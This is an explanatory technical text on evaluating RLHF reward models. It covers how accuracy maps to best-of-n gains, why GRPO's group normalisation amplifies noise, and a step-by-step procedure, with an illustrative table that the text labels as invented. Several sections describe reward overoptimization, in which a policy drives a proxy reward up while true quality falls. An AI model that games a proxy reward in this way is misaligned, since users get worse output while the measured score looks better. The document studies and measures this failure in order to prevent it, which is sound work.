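A reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own completions gives a rough forecast of how much the policy can gain from it. The forecast assumes that, for any one prompt, the model's scores and the true quality of the completions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For two completions, the difference in score and the difference in quality then behave like the projections of a random point onto two directions in a plane, separated by an angle θ with cos θ = ρ. The signs disagree when the point lands in one of two wedges of angle θ, which happens with probability θ/π. So

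accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same assumption and solves for the accuracy numerically, but the integral it uses simplifies to this formula.

### What best-of-16 gains at each accuracy

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 sampling therefore raises the reward model's score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations, and true quality by ρ × 1.77 of its own standard deviations. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16.

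| Accuracy | ρ | Gain in quality, standard deviations | Chance that the pick beats a fresh completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 58% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 78% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 88% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 94% |

The KL divergence and the rise in score are the same in every row, so a developer who watches only those two numbers can't tell a good reward model from one whose accuracy is close to chance.

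Drawing more samples doesn't make up for a weak reward model. The model with 52% accuracy would need roughly nine million samples to match the gain from two samples with the model with 70% accuracy.

Accuracy in the table means agreement with true quality, and accuracy measured against noisy labels understates it. If labels follow the true order 84% of the time, a model that is right about 70% of pairs will agree with only about 64% of the labels. The normal assumption ignores the possibility that a very high score indicates a problem with the completion, so the gains are optimistic for large n.

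### Why normalising within a group amplifies noise

Many policy training algorithms discard the size of the reward differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several completions for one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each completion.

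Suppose four completions score 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.015 and their standard deviation is 0.011, so their GRPO advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages, so GRPO gives them equal weight in the policy update. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 0.03 between the highest and lowest scores in the first set means that 50.7% of labelers would prefer the higher-scoring completion, while the difference of 3 in the second set means that 95% would.

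If the reward model has 52% accuracy, only 0.4% of the variance in its scores reflects quality (ρ² = 0.004). A reward model repeats the same errors across prompts, whereas random errors would partly cancel over thousands of them. If it slightly favours replies that open with an apology, every group pushes the policy towards apologies, and the normalisation makes each push as large as a strong preference would.

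*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true utility plus noise and reaches the same conclusion for Bradley-Terry reward models: dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments, removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt. With a fixed amount of noise, the bound doubles when the variance of the rewards halves.

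Pass-or-fail rewards largely avoid the problem because their standard deviation can't become tiny. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 if one completion passes and 0.50 if four do, so the divisor varies by a factor of only about 1.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this factor and contrasts pass-or-fail rewards with fractional ones in a task where a language model recommends items that people have named. With 40 respondents, a list that matches one person's answer can get the same advantage in its group as a list that matches all 40 gets in another. In one run with fractional rewards, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper treats this run as a worst case because another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

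The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), several popular methods differ mainly in how they handle this standard deviation. Another fix is to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which keeps a group with nearly equal scores from counting as much as one with clear differences. If the scores are nearly equal for every prompt, the reward model isn't ready to train a policy, and neither fix helps because Adam cancels the overall scale of the updates.

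### Overoptimization curves

For an ideal optimizer, the normal assumption also predicts that quality grows with the square root of the KL divergence and never falls. Weighting completions by e^(r/β), as the optimal policy does, shifts the mean of a normal distribution of scores without changing its width. A shift of t standard deviations has a KL divergence of t²/2, so a KL divergence of K raises the mean score by √(2K) standard deviations and mean quality by ρ√(2K).

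In practice it does fall, as Gao and colleagues measured with their gold reward model. With d = √KL, they fitted one curve to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

| Method | Gain in gold reward | Peak at d = | Gain at the peak | Gain is gone at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − β d) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the peak KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the peak KL |

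Here α describes the initial rise and β describes how quickly the gains run out. (This β is not the KL coefficient.) For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0, at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

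Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. More training data also helped, though less regularly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other. A limit on the reward model's score transfers better. When gold reward was plotted against that score, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning started more slowly and reached a higher peak.

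A KL penalty doesn't necessarily move the peak in gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold reward at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a penalty alone prevented the decline only at a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

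Using five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave better results. One method took the lowest of the five scores, and another took the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods, when combined with a KL penalty weight of only 0.01, prevented the decline without clearly reducing performance. The reward models were 60% to 75% accurate, and 25% of the training labels were wrong, which is closer to ordinary conditions than Gao and colleagues' noiseless labels. With noisy labels, a plain average of the five scores still led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average.

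Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that policies trained with DPO and similar methods get worse at high KL divergence, often before the end of the first epoch.

### How the number of pairs limits the gain

Gao and colleagues' formulas don't give the best KL divergence for a given amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues address this with a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain is at most

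σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits. The first is the √(2K) from the normal model, since no policy can raise the average quality further without moving more than K from its starting point. The second comes from the data, since the comparisons contain no information about responses they don't include. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the best of m normal draws lies at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

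Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. For large K and M, this case is within a factor of at most about √2 of the limit, so the gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K). It grows at the same rate if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model instead of always favouring the better response.

The experiments test mainly the part that depends on M. Aouad and colleagues fitted four curves to the peak gold reward of their proxies, which picked from up to 8,192 completions for each of 128 new prompts. Each curve has two free constants:

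| Growth with M | R², 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, noiseless labels |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't distinguish √(log M) from log M for these proxies, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). For proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and noiseless labels, √(log M) fits significantly better than the alternatives. The researchers get equally good fits when they reweight the completions by e^(r/β), as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, instead of picking the best one. They haven't tested the law with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

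If the law holds more widely, extra data brings slow but lasting gains. The increase from 24,000 to 192,000 pairs that the customer-support team considered earlier would raise the attainable gain by about 10%, ignoring p and any constant.

The law also suggests increasing the KL budget by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. It doesn't give the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 10,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 9.2 nats if p is 1 and 2.3 nats if p is 0.001. Since reinforcement learning uses KL divergence less efficiently than the ideal policy, the right budget for a PPO run could be much larger than either value.

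### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 cast doubt on how well accuracy predicts the result of policy training. Wen and colleagues made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain from training a policy on the proxy as a fraction of the gain from training on the gold model.

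The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems too harsh for correlations of this size, but policies trained on equally accurate proxies could perform quite differently. In a separate test, collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. The expected calibration error had almost no correlation with the PPO results (0.06), so calibration is a poor basis for choosing a reward model, though it matters for interpreting the loss. All ten reward models differed only in random label errors, however, and real ones may differ more systematically.

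Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. They define reward variance as the variance of the model's scores over completions that the policy would write to a prompt. When this variance is low, the gradient is small, however accurately the model ranks completions. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this lower limit on training time tenfold.

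To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. They built a sixth model by compressing the true reward so that it ranked all completions correctly but gave them nearly equal scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback completions |
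|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale, because doubling the scores quadruples their variance. The compressed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, some learned reward models improved the policy more than the true reward did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's completions and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

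The negative correlations depend partly on the compressed model, which would not arise in ordinary training. Ranking the five ordinary models by accuracy on the policy's own completions gives exactly the same order as ranking them by variance, while ranking them by accuracy on UltraFeedback gives almost the reverse. For these models, measuring accuracy on the policy's own completions would have been nearly as informative as measuring variance.

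High reward variance alone doesn't ensure good results either. In a second experiment with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy but poor accuracy. Training against it raised its score the most but didn't produce the best policies. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues add that accurate models are usually harder to exploit in long runs and that a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for best-of-n.

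Normalising scores within groups should remove much of the slow training that low variance causes, but it also magnifies every difference between scores, including noise. Low variance is harmless if the small differences are right, so developers need to know both how far apart the scores are and how often their order is correct.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They took these reward models from different points in training, and the accuracies of those for relevance ranged from 49% to 69%. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

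This is weak evidence for a general paradox. Other reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, scored the policies, and they were hardly better than the most accurate reward models in the experiment. A policy could have scored higher because those models overrated its outputs. The number of training steps changed along with accuracy, and the study used one dataset and one reward model architecture, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Reward variance might explain part of the result, since the best reward models gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness, though less variable ones for factuality.

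By contrast, higher accuracy or a lower loss went with better best-of-n picks in *RewardBench 2* and among Gao and colleagues' proxies. Together, the studies support using loss and accuracy to reject bad reward models, but not to choose between two good ones. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in taking the test pairs from the policy, but doing so reversed the ranking of reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Collecting some pairs from the policy is safer, and it also lets developers track how well the reward model does as the policy changes.

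### Retraining on fresh pairs

As training moves the policy away from its starting point, measurements on the original held-out pairs become less informative about how well the reward model scores the policy's current text. One remedy is to repeat the pipeline in rounds, collecting new pairs from the latest policy each time. Anthropic did this in 2022 because its reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data. It restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round.

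*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares ways of alternating reward model and policy training over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. The best method trained a new reward model on all the pairs collected so far and restarted the policy from its supervised version. Training only on the newest pairs, or on a constant-size dataset sampled from every round, worked less well.

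After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Continuing from the previous round's policy was much riskier: those policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

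These are small models with simulated labels, but companies also retrain in rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a production chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. The developers judged progress by experiments on live users, win rates in human comparisons and the reward model's performance. The live experiments measured engagement, which can rise without the answers getting better, so the human comparisons were an important check.

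### A procedure

Before training a policy, developers should collect at least 500 labelled pairs of the starting policy's completions, on prompts like those they will use in training. On these pairs, the reward model should meet three conditions:

- Its loss after rescaling is clearly below 0.693 and below the loss of a length baseline.
- Its accuracy is high enough to be useful. About 60% is a reasonable minimum, since at that level best-of-16 gains about half a standard deviation.
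- Its scores for completions to the same prompt differ by more than noise. One test is to train a second reward model with another random seed and correlate the two models' scores within each prompt. If their errors were independent, the correlation would be ρ², or 0.35 at 70% accuracy and almost zero at 52%. A value near zero means the differences are mostly noise. A high value could come from a shared shortcut, so it doesn't prove that the model is good.

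The next step is to test best-of-n sampling, which needs no policy training. People compare the reward model's pick with a fresh completion for n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, which correspond to KL divergences of 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. If the win rate at n = 16 is near 53% instead of 78%, the reward model isn't ready, though noisy labels will move both figures towards 50%. If the win rate stops rising between two values of n, the reward model's average score at that point is a cautious limit for the first PPO run.

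Developers can't set the KL budget for PPO directly from the trial, because the two methods use KL divergence so differently. They have to find it by checking the policy at intervals. Gains grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so it makes sense to check at evenly spaced values of √KL.

At each check, the developers freeze the reward model, sample two completions from the current policy for each of 500 prompts and have people label them. They also ask people to compare the current policy's completions with the starting policy's. Suppose the customer-support team does this with its 70% reward model. The figures are invented:

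| KL, nats | Mean score | Accuracy on fresh pairs | Loss on fresh pairs | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 70% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 67% | 0.62 | 60% |
| 9 | 1.3 | 62% | 0.66 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 57% | 0.71 | 65% |
| 25 | 2.2 | 53% | 0.79 | 58% |

The mean score rises throughout, so it gives no warning. The drop in win rate from 66% to 65% is well within sampling error, but by then the loss on fresh pairs has risen above its chance level. The team should stop at 16 nats and go back to the checkpoint at 9 nats. If it waited for a clear fall in the win rate, it would keep training until 25 nats.

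Accuracy can also fall because the policy's completions have become more alike, which makes the pairs harder for people too. To check this, the team gets second labels for the pairs collected at 16 nats. If agreement has dropped from 73% to 68%, the lowest possible loss is between 0.44 and 0.50. The reward model's loss of 0.71 is far above that, so people can still see differences that the reward model doesn't capture, and retraining is worthwhile. The team adds the fresh pairs to all the old ones, holds out some prompts for measurement, trains a new reward model from the original backbone and restarts the policy from its supervised version. If agreement had instead fallen close to 50%, more labels of the same kind would add little, and the team should keep its best checkpoint and stop.
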